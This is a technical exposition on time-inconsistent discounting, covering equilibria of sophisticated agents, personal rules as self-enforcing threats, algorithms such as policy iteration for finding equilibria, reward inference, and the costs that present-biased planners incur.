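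In the left branch, the agent takes the 4 at once, as before. In the right branch, the self at time 3 would wait, because taking 1 and finishing is worth 3 to it, while taking 1 followed by 3 is worth 6. The self at time 2 can therefore rely on it to wait, so it continues and gets a value of 9 instead of 8. The agent thus chooses rewards of 4, 0 and 0 over 1, 1 and 3 in the left branch and makes the opposite choice in the right branch, although both sequences are available in both branches.

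An ordinary maximiser with weights $d_2$, $d_3$ and $d_4$ would need $4d_2 > d_2 + d_3 + 3d_4$ for the choice on the left and the reverse inequality for the choice on the right. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no discount vector produces both choices, but they overlook ties. With weights of 1, 1 and 2/3, all three options in the left branch are worth 4, as are the two relevant sequences in the right branch, so the sophisticated policy is one of the optimal policies for that vector.

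A small change repairs the example. Raise the immediate reward in the right branch from 4 to 4.2. The self at time 2 still continues, since 8.4 is less than 9. Even allowing ties, a single vector must now satisfy

$$4d_2 \;\ge\; d_2 + d_3 + 3d_4 \;\ge\; 4.2\,d_2 .$$

This forces $d_2$ to be zero, and then $d_3$ and $d_4$ must be zero as well. The vector therefore gives no weight to any of these rewards, which makes every policy optimal.

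The sophisticated agent's choice at time 2 depends on the early exit at time 3, even though it doesn't take that exit in either branch. A larger reward for the exit would tempt the next self, so the agent avoids the situation. A maximiser with fixed weights never responds to an unchosen option in this way.

In some problems, a single list of weights does account for a person's behaviour. In the spending problem with logarithmic well-being, naive and sophisticated persons follow the same path, and a consistent person with fixed weights would plan that path too. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls such a plan effectively consistent. This is a counterexample to the objection by Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973), in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making*, that a naive person's behaviour, looked at afterwards, makes no sense from any point of view.

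### Many equilibria in the delay environment

A sophisticated agent may have several equilibria to choose from. Suppose an agent with a receding horizon of $H \ge 2$ steps is in the delay environment, where it can stop once and the reward for stopping rises from 1/2 towards 1. Since the agent can stop at a given date only if it has waited at every earlier one, a policy amounts to a list of the dates at which the agent would stop if it had not stopped earlier.

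The self at time $t$ considers what the next $H-1$ selves would do. If any of them would stop, waiting brings a larger reward within the window, so the self at time $t$ waits. If none of them would, waiting brings no reward within the window, so it stops.

Now let $s$ be a date at which the agent would stop. The selves at times $s+1$ to $s+H-1$ must all wait, because otherwise the self at time $s$ would not stop. The self at time $s+1$ waits only if one of the next $H-1$ selves would stop, and the self at time $s+H$ is the only one of those that can. Consecutive stopping dates are therefore exactly $H$ steps apart. The first falls among the first $H$ dates, because the self at time 1 either stops or relies on one of the next $H-1$ selves to stop. Any of those $H$ dates can be the first stopping date, and it determines all the others, so there are exactly $H$ equilibria.

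Lattimore and Hutter give the case $H=2$. In one equilibrium the agent would stop at every odd date, so it stops at time 1 and gets 1/2. In the other it would stop at every even date, so it waits once and gets 2/3. With $H=5$ the possible rewards run from 1/2 to 5/6. All of these are better than the naive agent's zero. The highest is the reward the first self would precommit to, so the best equilibrium has no regret.

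These equilibria come from games that end at a known date $n$. In such a game, the last self stops, the $H-1$ selves before it wait, the one before them stops, and the pattern repeats back to the first self. Each of these games has only one equilibrium, which depends on the remainder when $n$ is divided by $H$. With $H=2$, the agent stops at time 1 if $n$ is odd and at time 2 if it is even. Because the solution keeps switching as $n$ grows instead of converging, the existence proof has to pick out a subsequence.

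Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose between the two equilibria because it moves first, and that it should wait to get 2/3. But the second self could use the same argument. It would rather play the equilibrium in which the agent stops at odd dates, because that gives 3/4 at time 3. If every self picks its favourite equilibrium, the agent never stops. The first self gets its 2/3 only if the second self treats the choice of equilibrium as settled.

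### Rules that depend on the past

In the delay environment there is nothing for the agent to remember except that it has waited. In other environments, a self's choice can depend on what earlier selves did, and this can support much better equilibria. Suppose that at every step the agent can pay 1 to receive 1.5 one step later. It has quasi-hyperbolic weights with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$. (Adding 1 to every reward and dividing by 2.5 would bring them all between 0 and 1 without affecting any choice.) A single investment is worth

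$$-1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 1.5 = -0.325$$

to the self that makes it. If no later self will ever invest, the current self should not invest either, so "never invest" is an equilibrium.

Each self would nevertheless like its successors to invest. The next self's investment, for example, is worth $0.5 \times (-0.9 + 0.81 \times 1.5)$, or about 0.16, to the current self, because both the cost and the return are still in the future. Now consider the rule "invest until someone fails, then never again". If nobody has failed, the self that chooses now expects to pay 1 and then gain a net 0.5 at every later step. This is worth

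$$-1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = -1 + 2.25 = 1.25 ,$$

leaving out the return on the previous investment, which it receives either way. If it fails to invest, no later self will invest, and it gets zero. So it invests. After a failure, "never invest" is an equilibrium, so the selves that carry out the threat have no reason to depart from it.

The penalty for failing to invest need not last forever. If the agent skips the next three investments and then resumes, failing is worth about 1.15 to the self that fails, less than the 1.25 from investing. Skipping only two is not enough, because failing would then be worth 1.28. The agent must also care enough about the future. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta$ below 0.8, even the threat never to invest again does not prevent failure.

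The psychiatrist George Ainslie had described willpower in similar terms. In his account, a person keeps a personal rule, such as never drinking alone, because breaking it once would make them less confident of keeping it later. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) treats this as bargaining between a person's present and future selves. Laibson described his work on quasi-hyperbolic discounting as formalising and extending Ainslie's largely qualitative account.

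Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015) use this idea in *Poverty and Self-Control* to explain how poverty can sustain itself. They study people with quasi-hyperbolic preferences who can save but face a borrowing limit. They interpret Ainslie's personal rules as subgame-perfect equilibria, in which people reward and punish themselves through their own later behaviour, and argue that low assets can weaken this self-control. The investment example suggests one possible reason, since a rule works only if people would lose enough by breaking it. If each investment returned 1.2 instead of 1.5, keeping the rule would be worth $-0.1$, and the threat to stop investing would not deter them.

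A known end date also removes the threat. The last self that can invest gains nothing by following the rule, so it does not invest. The self before it then has no reason to invest either, and so on back to the start. The only equilibrium is "never invest", however distant the end date. The existence proof builds its equilibrium from games with an end date, so in this environment it always yields "never invest" rather than the better rule.

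### Choosing among equilibria

An agent that follows "invest until someone fails" may want to abandon the policy after a failure. Under the policy, every self from then on gets zero, though they could all get 1.25 by forgiving the failure and starting again. But if the agent expects to forgive itself, the original threat to stop investing isn't credible.

Kocherlakota's *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996) addressed this problem with a stricter notion of equilibrium. Nozawa's *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (2015) describes it as a refinement of subgame perfection for time-inconsistent agents with an infinite horizon. The agent's prospects must be equally good after every history, so that it never wishes to start again, and no other equilibrium with this property may be better. In the investment problem, "never invest" is the only policy that meets these conditions.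 A rule that always called for investment would also give every self the same prospects, but it has no penalty for skipping, so each self would do better to skip its own investment.

The condition therefore removes the threats that look least credible, but it also removes all the benefits of personal rules. How much weight the condition deserves depends on whether an agent can refuse to forgive itself. Ainslie's account suggests that people sometimes can, because a lapse changes what they expect of themselves, and a new resolution may not restore the earlier expectation.

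Caplin and Leahy (2006), in *The recursive approach to time inconsistency*, question whether the strategic approach is needed. They prove that an agent can construct an optimal strategy recursively for a class of random problems with a last date, and they argue for this method over searching for subgame-perfect equilibria. In the investment problem with a last date, working backwards gives "never invest".

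Lattimore and Hutter called the choice between equilibria "surprisingly understudied" and saw it as another reason to give agents consistent discounts. A sophisticated agent also has to know every later self's discount vector. If it is wrong about how its discount weights will change, it may take precautions against a change of mind that never happens.

### Whether it is rational to play an equilibrium

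In the three-step example, the sophisticated agent takes the 4, which is worth 8 to the first self and nothing to the second. Both selves would have done better under the precommitted policy of continuing and then waiting, which is worth 9 to the first self and 6 to the second. But the second self would not wait, because once it has the choice, the alternative is worth 9 to it and waiting is worth only 6.

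The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational agent can avoid such losses by being resolute. A resolute agent plans to continue and then wait, and at time 2 it waits because that was the plan. It doesn't need ropes or fines to hold it to the plan, and it never gives up a reward just to keep a later self out of temptation. On this view, an agent's selves are parts of one life and can cooperate, and a theory that makes every self worse off is a poor account of rationality.

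Strotz had already held that today's agent is "a different person with a new discount function", and that it is not rational to follow a plan only because it was once the best. The second self benefits from the first self's belief that it will wait, but by time 2 it already has that benefit, and waiting would only reduce its value from 9 to 6.

Rabinowicz (1995) describes the sophisticated agent as one that relies on its own future rationality. Such an agent counts a plan as feasible only if backward induction supports every later step. The resolute plan fails this test at time 2. A defender of resolute choice can answer that the test begs the question, because it assumes that a rational agent at time 2 considers only its current weights. If having made a plan can itself be a reason to act, the resolute plan is feasible.

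The dispute partly depends on what the discount vector represents. If $d^2$ reflects everything the agent cares about at time 2, including any wish to keep to its plans, then waiting goes against the agent's own preferences and the sophisticated analysis is right. If the agent has such a wish and $d^2$ does not reflect it, the rewards or the weights are incomplete. Adding a bonus of slightly more than 1 at time 2 for keeping to the plan would make waiting worth more than 9 to the second self, and the resolute plan would then be an equilibrium.

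The first self has good reason to want a resolute successor, but it can't create one just by wanting it. If the agent could make itself resolute at time 1, it would be precommitting, and that option belongs in the description of the environment as another action. In the investment problem, the agent can keep to its plan without precommitting because each self has its own reason to invest. The three-step choice, by contrast, happens only once, so no later investment or other cooperation depends on whether the second self waits.

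## Computing policies under time-inconsistent discounts

In a sophisticated policy, each self's action must be the best one for that self, given what the other selves do. Standard reinforcement learning methods solve the simpler problem of finding a policy that maximises one value, and they can fail when the selves disagree about which value to maximise.

### Why one value is not enough

In a Markov decision process with geometric discounting, an agent can find its best policy from the Bellman equation

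$$V(s) = \max_a \big\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \,\big\},$$

where $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the next one. The number $V(s')$ does two jobs. It is the value that the next self will maximise, and after multiplication by $\gamma$ it is also the value that the present self puts on everything after the current step.

Under any sliding discount that is not geometric, the present self and the next self weigh the same future rewards in different proportions. Let the weights be $w_0 = 1, w_1, w_2, \dots$ The next self gives its first two rewards weights $w_0$ and $w_1$, while the present self gives them $w_1$ and $w_2$. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.8$, the next self weighs its first three rewards at 1, 0.4 and 0.32, and the present self at 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256. The next self may therefore maximise its own value by taking an action that the present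 self would not want it to take.

The repair is to compute two values for each policy $\pi$:

$$J^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} w_k\, r_k\Big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} w_{k+1}\, r_k\Big].$$

Both sums start from state $s$. The first is the value to the self that acts there, and the second is the value to the self one step earlier. They satisfy

$$J^\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')] ,$$

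and $\pi$ is an equilibrium if, in every state, its action maximises $r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, build their theory on this pair. There is no maximum in the definition of $V^\pi$, because the present self has to take its successors' behaviour as it is.

For quasi-hyperbolic weights, $V^\pi$ is easy to compute because it equals $\beta\delta U^\pi$, where $U^\pi$ is the policy's ordinary geometric value, with $U^\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}[U^\pi(s')]$. For a general discount curve, the value with weights starting at $w_1$ depends on the value with weights starting at $w_2$, and so on, and this recursion ends only if there is a last date. One can instead write the curve as an average of geometric curves, compute a value for each discount factor and average the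 results. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* approximates hyperbolic discounting this way with a finite set of discount factors. For a fixed policy, the averaging itself adds no error, because the value is linear in the weights.

### A task that each self would leave to the next

Suppose that an agent with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.8$ can do a task once, at any step it likes. The task costs 1 when the agent does it and pays 3.5 one step later. Doing it now is worth

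$$-1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 3.5 = 0.4 ,$$

and leaving it to the next self is worth

$$0.5 \times (-0.8 + 0.64 \times 3.5) = 0.72 .$$

Until the agent does the task, it is always in the same state. A deterministic policy based on the state alone can therefore only be "always do it" or "never do it", and neither is an equilibrium. Under "always do it", the next self would do the task, so the present self prefers to wait, which is worth 0.72, rather than do it now, which is worth 0.4. Under "never do it", waiting is worth nothing, so the present self should do the task now.

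Policies that also depend on the date escape the problem. Each further step of waiting multiplies 0.72 by 0.8:

| Steps until a later self does the task | Value to the present self |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 0.369 |

Each self will wait up to three steps for a later self to act, but not four. Acting at every fourth step is therefore an equilibrium, and there are four such policies, one for each possible first step at which the agent acts. Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem allows for these date-dependent policies because a history includes the date.

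A policy based on the state alone can still be an equilibrium if it randomises. Suppose that every self does the task with probability $p$. The geometric value $U$ of arriving at a step with the task undone satisfies

$$U = p\,(-1 + 0.8 \times 3.5) + (1-p)\, 0.8\, U , \qquad\text{so}\qquad U = \frac{1.8\,p}{0.2 + 0.8\,p} .$$

The present self values waiting at $\beta\delta U = 0.4\,U$. A self is willing to randomise only if doing the task and waiting are equally good, which requires $U = 1$ and hence $p = 0.2$.

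No self gains from randomising. Each self values the randomised policy at 0.4, whereas under each of the four date-based policies the self that acts gets 0.4 and the ones that wait get more. But a date-based policy requires a clock, and all the selves must expect the same one of the four. The naive agent does worse than any of these policies because at every step it plans to do the task at the next step, so it never does it.

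### When randomised equilibria exist

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that a randomised equilibrium that depends only on the state exists for general discount functions, provided there are finitely many states and the discounted rewards have a finite sum. They also assume that the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions, and that rewards and transition probabilities do not change too abruptly with the action. The theorem therefore does not cover a task with only two options, but it does cover a version where the agent chooses an effort $u$ between 0 and 1, completes the task with probability $u$, and receives a penalty proportional to $u$. In that version, a constant effort of 0.2 is an equilibrium without randomising.

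This works because the reward is linear in effort. Bayraktar and colleagues give a two-state example in which the reward is convex in the action, so each self prefers one of the two extreme actions to anything in between. Only four deterministic policies that depend on the current state could then be equilibria, and under each of them the agent would do better to switch actions in one of the states. A randomised equilibrium still exists. Under geometric discounting, by contrast, some deterministic policy always does as well as the best randomised one.

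The existence proof adds a small bonus for randomness to the reward, namely the entropy of the agent's choice multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Without the bonus, a tiny change in $V^\pi$ can make the best action jump, as it does in the task when $p$ passes 0.2. With the bonus, the best choice is always to take each action $a$ with a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]}{\lambda}\right),$$

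which changes smoothly with $V^\pi$. A fixed-point theorem then gives an equilibrium for every positive $\lambda$, and as $\lambda$ goes to zero some sequence of these equilibria converges to one for the original problem.

Randomising is also unnecessary in environments that are sure to end within a set number of steps. Skalse and Abate prove that these environments have a deterministic sophisticated policy based on the state for any discount function. The agent can never return to a state it has left, so backward induction can run over the states. The task is different because the agent can stay in the same state forever.

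### Backward induction when the discount factor varies

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an equilibrium exists, but their proof doesn't show how to find one. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for agents like the one that resets its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5. The self at time $t$ discounts its whole future by a constant factor $g(t)$ and knows which factors the later selves will use.

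They assume that $g(t)$ converges and that its limit is not what they call a degenerate point, a discount factor at which two policies are both optimal even though their values differ at other factors. If an agent chooses between 0.7 now and 1 a step later, 0.7 is a degenerate point. The difference between the values of two policies is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$, so there are only finitely many such points. From some time $T$ on, all the factors lie in an interval that contains no degenerate point, so all the selves have the same optimal policies even though their factors still differ. In the example, selves whose factors approach 0.9 all wait once the factors stay above 0.7.

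Those selves can follow an ordinary optimal policy. The algorithm then works back from $T$ to the start. At each time $t$, it computes what the later selves' actions are worth under the factor $g(t)$ and picks the best action for the self at time $t$. Every self needs its own set of values for every later date up to $T$, so the work grows with $T^2$, whereas a consistent agent needs only one set per date.

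Gan and colleagues also prove that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can always answer in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. This holds even if the discount factor is constant up to time $T$ and zero afterwards. If $T$ is 1,000,000, writing it down takes only 20 binary digits, but backward induction takes a million steps.

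The problem is hard because the last date $T$ can be distant, not because the agent's selves disagree. The proof reduces an older problem to this one. In the older problem, the agent plans up to a last date with a constant discount factor, so it is time-consistent, but a distant last date still makes planning hard. In both problems, the hardness disappears if the description must have length at least $T$.

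The assumption about degenerate points matters in practice because a designer may not know where they lie. Gan and colleagues drop this assumption by seeking only an approximate equilibrium, in which no self can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Values change continuously with the discount factor, so the algorithm can treat $g(t)$ as constant once it has almost stopped changing, and work backwards from there as before. The running time depends on how quickly $g(t)$ converges, and the bound requires its limit to be below 1 by a known margin.

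### Policy iteration and its cycles

Backward induction must start from a last date or from a time after which the selves agree. When neither exists, a natural substitute is policy iteration, which starts from any policy, computes the value of what follows, switches every self to its best action given that value, and repeats. Under geometric discounting, no round can lower the policy's value in any state, which is the usual reason the method converges.

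In the task example, repeatedly switching to the best response produces a cycle. If the starting policy is "always do it", every self's best response is to wait, so the next policy is "never do it". The best response to that is to do the task, which brings back the first policy. The switch from "always do it" to "never do it" lowers the value to each self from 0.4 to 0, although each self's change would have been an improvement for that self if the others had not changed.

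Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, study when such iteration succeeds. They extend the existence of randomised equilibria to infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, and then analyse policy iteration with an entropy bonus. For discounts that are averages of geometric curves, none with a factor above $\rho_0$, and under further conditions on the rewards and transitions, they prove that the distance from the equilibrium shrinks in every round by at least the factor

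$$\theta = \frac{\rho_0\, C_1}{\lambda\,(1 - \rho_0 C_0)} ,$$

provided that $\rho_0 C_0$ and $\theta$ are both below 1. The constants $C_0$ and $C_1$ depend on the environment. When the condition holds, the equilibrium with the bonus is also unique. In a six-state test with an average of the factors 0.85 and 0.10, the change from one round to the next fell exponentially.

Strong discounting helps by making each self care less about what the others do, and the entropy bonus helps by softening each self's response. But the bonus also changes the problem. Cao and Wang show that after many rounds a self may still gain an amount of order $\lambda(1 + |\ln\lambda|)$ by deviating in the original problem, so a designer would want a small $\lambda$. However, $\theta$ grows as $\lambda$ shrinks, so for a given discount the guarantee stops holding before $\lambda$ reaches zero, and getting arbitrarily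 close to a true equilibrium is no longer assured.

They also give an example in which the iteration fails. An agent receives a penalty of 2 at every step it spends in a bad state. It can choose any chance $a$ of leaving for good, for an extra penalty of $4a$. The weight on a reward $k$ steps away is the average of $0.99^k$ and $0.01^k$, so the first four weights are 1, 0.5, 0.490 and 0.485. This is very nearly a quasi-hyperbolic curve with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.99$, and the agent is in much the same situation as the agent with the task.

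If the next self leaves at once, it will incur a penalty of 6, which the present self discounts to 3. That is less than the extra penalty of 4 for leaving now, so the present self stays. If later selves will hardly ever leave, their discounted penalties add up to about 51, so the present self leaves. With $\lambda = 0.01$, policy iteration ends up alternating between these two responses. The equilibrium lies between them, with an average chance of leaving of about 0.485 per step. The discounted later penalties then total about 4, so the present self is almost indifferent between leaving and staying.

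Smaller steps can prevent this kind of overshooting. If the probability of doing the task moves only 1% of the way towards the best response in each round, it ends up fluctuating between about 0.198 and 0.208, close to the equilibrium at 0.2. This example has only one state and one probability, so it does not show that small steps work in general.

A finite horizon also removes the difficulty. The last self's best action depends on no other self, so it is right after one round. The self before it is right after two rounds, and with $n$ selves the iteration finishes in at most $n$ rounds. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (Huang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves convergence for continuous time with a finite horizon, where this counting argument does not apply. The proof shows that the differences between successive rounds shrink exponentially, so the policies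 converge, and that their limit is an equilibrium of the problem with an entropy bonus. It does not rely on the policy improving each round or assume in advance that an equilibrium exists. It covers only systems in which the agent's actions affect the average direction of change but not the size of the random fluctuations.

### Learning an equilibrium from experience

These algorithms need to know how the environment works. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) proposes one that learns from trial and error, also in continuous time with a finite horizon. It separates the two values by working in two stages. One stage holds fixed the functions that describe how each self judges later outcomes, which leaves an ordinary time-consistent problem with a modified reward. The algorithm then improves the policy by gradient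 steps. The other stage holds the policy fixed and updates those functions to match the outcomes the policy produces.

Guo and colleagues prove that the repeated updates within the second stage converge, but not that alternating between the two stages does. This gap is substantial because policy iteration can cycle. In practice, they smooth the updates by averaging successive versions of the learned functions, which is similar to taking small steps.

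Guo and colleagues tested the algorithm on two investment problems. In the first, an investor dislikes variance, which causes inconsistency even without unusual discounting. In the second, a portfolio has to track a target under non-exponential discounting. The learned policies came close to the known solutions in both. For the first problem, however, they gave the learner functions of the same mathematical form as the true solution, so it only had to find the parameter values. In the second, the learned policy varied noticeably more between independent runs than it did under exponential discounting.

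### Methods that compute the precommitted policy

Most reinforcement learning methods for non-exponential discounts maximise the value at the starting time and let the policy depend on the date, rather than looking for an equilibrium. Schultheis and colleagues do this in continuous time by training a network to satisfy a version of the Bellman equation in which the hazard rate may change. Moghimi and colleagues use backward induction, with an objective that depends on the riskiness of the agent's total reward as well as its average.

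Bayraktar and colleagues object that such policies are "unsustainable", because a later self will want to depart from them. This can happen in a grid example from Moghimi and colleagues, where an agent can move only up or right, towards one of six targets on the diagonal. The fourth target gives a reward of 20 for certain after eight moves, and the sixth gives 40 or 30, with equal chances, after twelve. For an agent with hyperbolic weights and a strong dislike of risk, the best plan at the start is to go for the sixth. If its route takes it next to the fourth target after seven moves, a self that restarts the hyperbolic curve there will take the 20, because it counts the 20 in full and the sixth target at no more than 8.

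The reply is that the later self need not restart the discount curve. If the weights are probabilities of survival, as Schultheis and colleagues interpret them, the two targets keep their original relative weights of 1/8 and 1/12, and the agent continues to the sixth. Moghimi and colleagues therefore call their method time-consistent.

Both sides describe the same policy but disagree about who will carry it out. The objection applies to a person whose discount curve always starts from the present, and to a machine that replans with its clock reset to zero. It has little force against a program that looks up the action for each date, or one whose designer has tied the discount weights to fixed dates. The critics are right, though, that computing such a policy does not help predict the behavior of someone who cannot commit to it.

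The method in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* does not fit either description neatly. Its policy does not depend on the date, so, as Schultheis and colleagues note, it does not capture changes of preference over time. Also, an agent that learns the best value separately for each discount factor and then averages these values may overestimate what it can achieve, because each value assumes different later behaviour. Suppose that the next self can take a reward of 0.7 at once or 1 a step later, and that the discount is an equal mixture of the factors 0.5 and 0.9. The best value is 0.35 under the factor 0.5, which favours the 0.7, and 0.81 under the factor 0.9, which favours waiting. Their average is 0.58, but the next self must choose one option, and the present self values taking the 0.7 at 0.49 and waiting at 0.53.

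### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the calculation by inferring the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour, for example to find out what a person wants. This requires an assumption about how the agent makes decisions, and Skalse and Abate show how much the inferred rewards depend on this assumption.

In Skalse and Abate's example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later gives $-16$, and the benefits one step after that give 30. At any point before exercising, the person can go home for a reward of 0. With hyperbolic weights and $\kappa = 1$, the full plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$ at the start. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$. A precommitted person (their term is "resolute") buys the membership and exercises, a naive one buys it and goes home, and a sophisticated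 one goes home straight away.

An observer who assumes that people are time-consistent will misinterpret someone who buys a gym membership and never uses it. A time-consistent agent would not pay for a membership it would never use, so the observer would have to conclude that the person enjoys buying memberships. Someone who goes straight home may seem to think exercise is not worth the effort, but may be a sophisticated agent who would value a way to commit to exercising.

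Knowing what kind of agent we are observing is not enough to identify its reward function. Skalse and Abate consider agents that choose better actions more often, so that the frequencies reveal how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. They prove that even unlimited data of this kind can leave too many reward functions open. Suppose an action gives some reward now and some a step later, and the observed agent weighs the later reward at one half. A reward of 0.5 now and nothing later then produces the same behaviour as nothing now and 1 later. If we advise the agent using a geometric discount with $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the action is worth 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. When the alternative is an immediate reward of 0.6, we should therefore recommend the action only in the second case.

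The theorem covers nearly every environment that ends within a set number of steps. Whatever the true rewards are, some other reward function produces the same observed behaviour but has different best policies under geometric discounting, unless the observed agent's weight on the next step equals $\gamma$. The result concerns behaviour observed in a single environment. If the observer could also watch the agent choose the later reward on its own, they could distinguish the two explanations in the example.

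One reward function can have several sophisticated policies with different values. To get a definite prediction, Skalse and Abate select the policy that chooses evenly among equally good actions, but a real person may follow a different one.

### How much each kind of planner can lose

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, model a task as a graph in which an agent travels from a start to a goal and each edge has a cost. The agent has quasi-hyperbolic weights with $\delta = 1$, so it multiplies the cost of the next edge by $b = 1/\beta$ and leaves later costs unchanged. They evaluate the agent's path by its total cost, with all edges weighted equally, rather than by the weights the agent has at the start.

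In one of their graphs, with $b = 2$, the agent can take a route with costs of 16, 2 and 2, or start with an edge of cost 8 and then choose between 8 and 8 or 2 and 16. The naive agent plans on 8, 8 and 8, but after the first edge it prefers the edge of cost 2, so its total cost is 26 instead of the minimum of 20. A sophisticated agent foresees this but takes the same route, because it still prefers low costs now. It counts that route as $8 + 18/2 = 17$ and the route with the lowest total cost as $16 + 4/2 = 18$.

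Foresight does limit the damage. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove that a sophisticated agent never pays more than $b$ times the lowest possible cost. A short argument by backward induction shows why. Let $C(v)$ be the true cost of the agent's route from point $v$, $C^*(v)$ the lowest possible cost, and $c(v,w)$ the cost of the edge from $v$ to $w$. Suppose that the bound holds at every later point, and let $w^*$ be the next point on the cheapest route. Going there would seem to cost

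$$b\,c(v,w^*) + C(w^*) \;\le\; b\,\big(c(v,w^*) + C^*(w^*)\big) = b\,C^*(v) .$$

The edge the agent chooses has a perceived cost no higher than this, and its true cost is no higher than its perceived cost, so $C(v) \le b\,C^*(v)$.

A naive agent has no such protection. Suppose it must do a chore on one of days 0 to 10, and the effort required starts at 1 and grows by half every day. With $b = 2$, doing the chore today always seems to take twice today's effort, while doing it tomorrow seems to take only 1.5 times today's effort, so the agent puts it off until the last day. Kleinberg and Oren prove that any graph in which a naive agent spends far more effort than necessary must contain a large structure of this kind, in which the agent keeps postponing the same step.

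If the agent is collecting a reward instead, the comparison is reversed. Let the same growing number be a prize that the agent can take once:

| | Cost of the chore | Size of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 57.7 |
| Naive agent | 57.7 | 38.4 |
| Sophisticated agent | 1 | 1 |

This is a larger-scale version of the preproperation that O'Donoghue and Rabin describe. The naive agent takes its reward one day early, while the sophisticated agent foresees every later lapse and takes the earliest reward. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always gets at least $1/b$ of the best possible total reward, while a sophisticated agent may get a fraction that is exponentially small in the size of the graph.

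The protection against high costs also depends on what the agent believes about its own bias. Suppose its true factor is $b$ but it believes the factor is $b'$. If $b'$ is too high, the agent's total cost is still at most $b'$ times the lowest possible. If $b'$ is even slightly too low, its losses can be as large as a naive agent's. This can happen with a chore whose cost grows each day by a factor between $b'$ and $b$, because the agent keeps putting it off in the belief that it will do it the next day.

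Larger incentives do not always help a sophisticated agent either. Kleinberg and colleagues construct graphs in which the agent sets out for one prize at the goal but not for a bigger one. The bigger prize would make some later self willing to take a high-effort route, and the earlier self declines to start because it would bear part of that effort. Removing options can work better. In problems where the agent collects rewards, Kleinberg and colleagues show that removing a small fraction of the edges in advance is enough to avoid the exponentially large losses.
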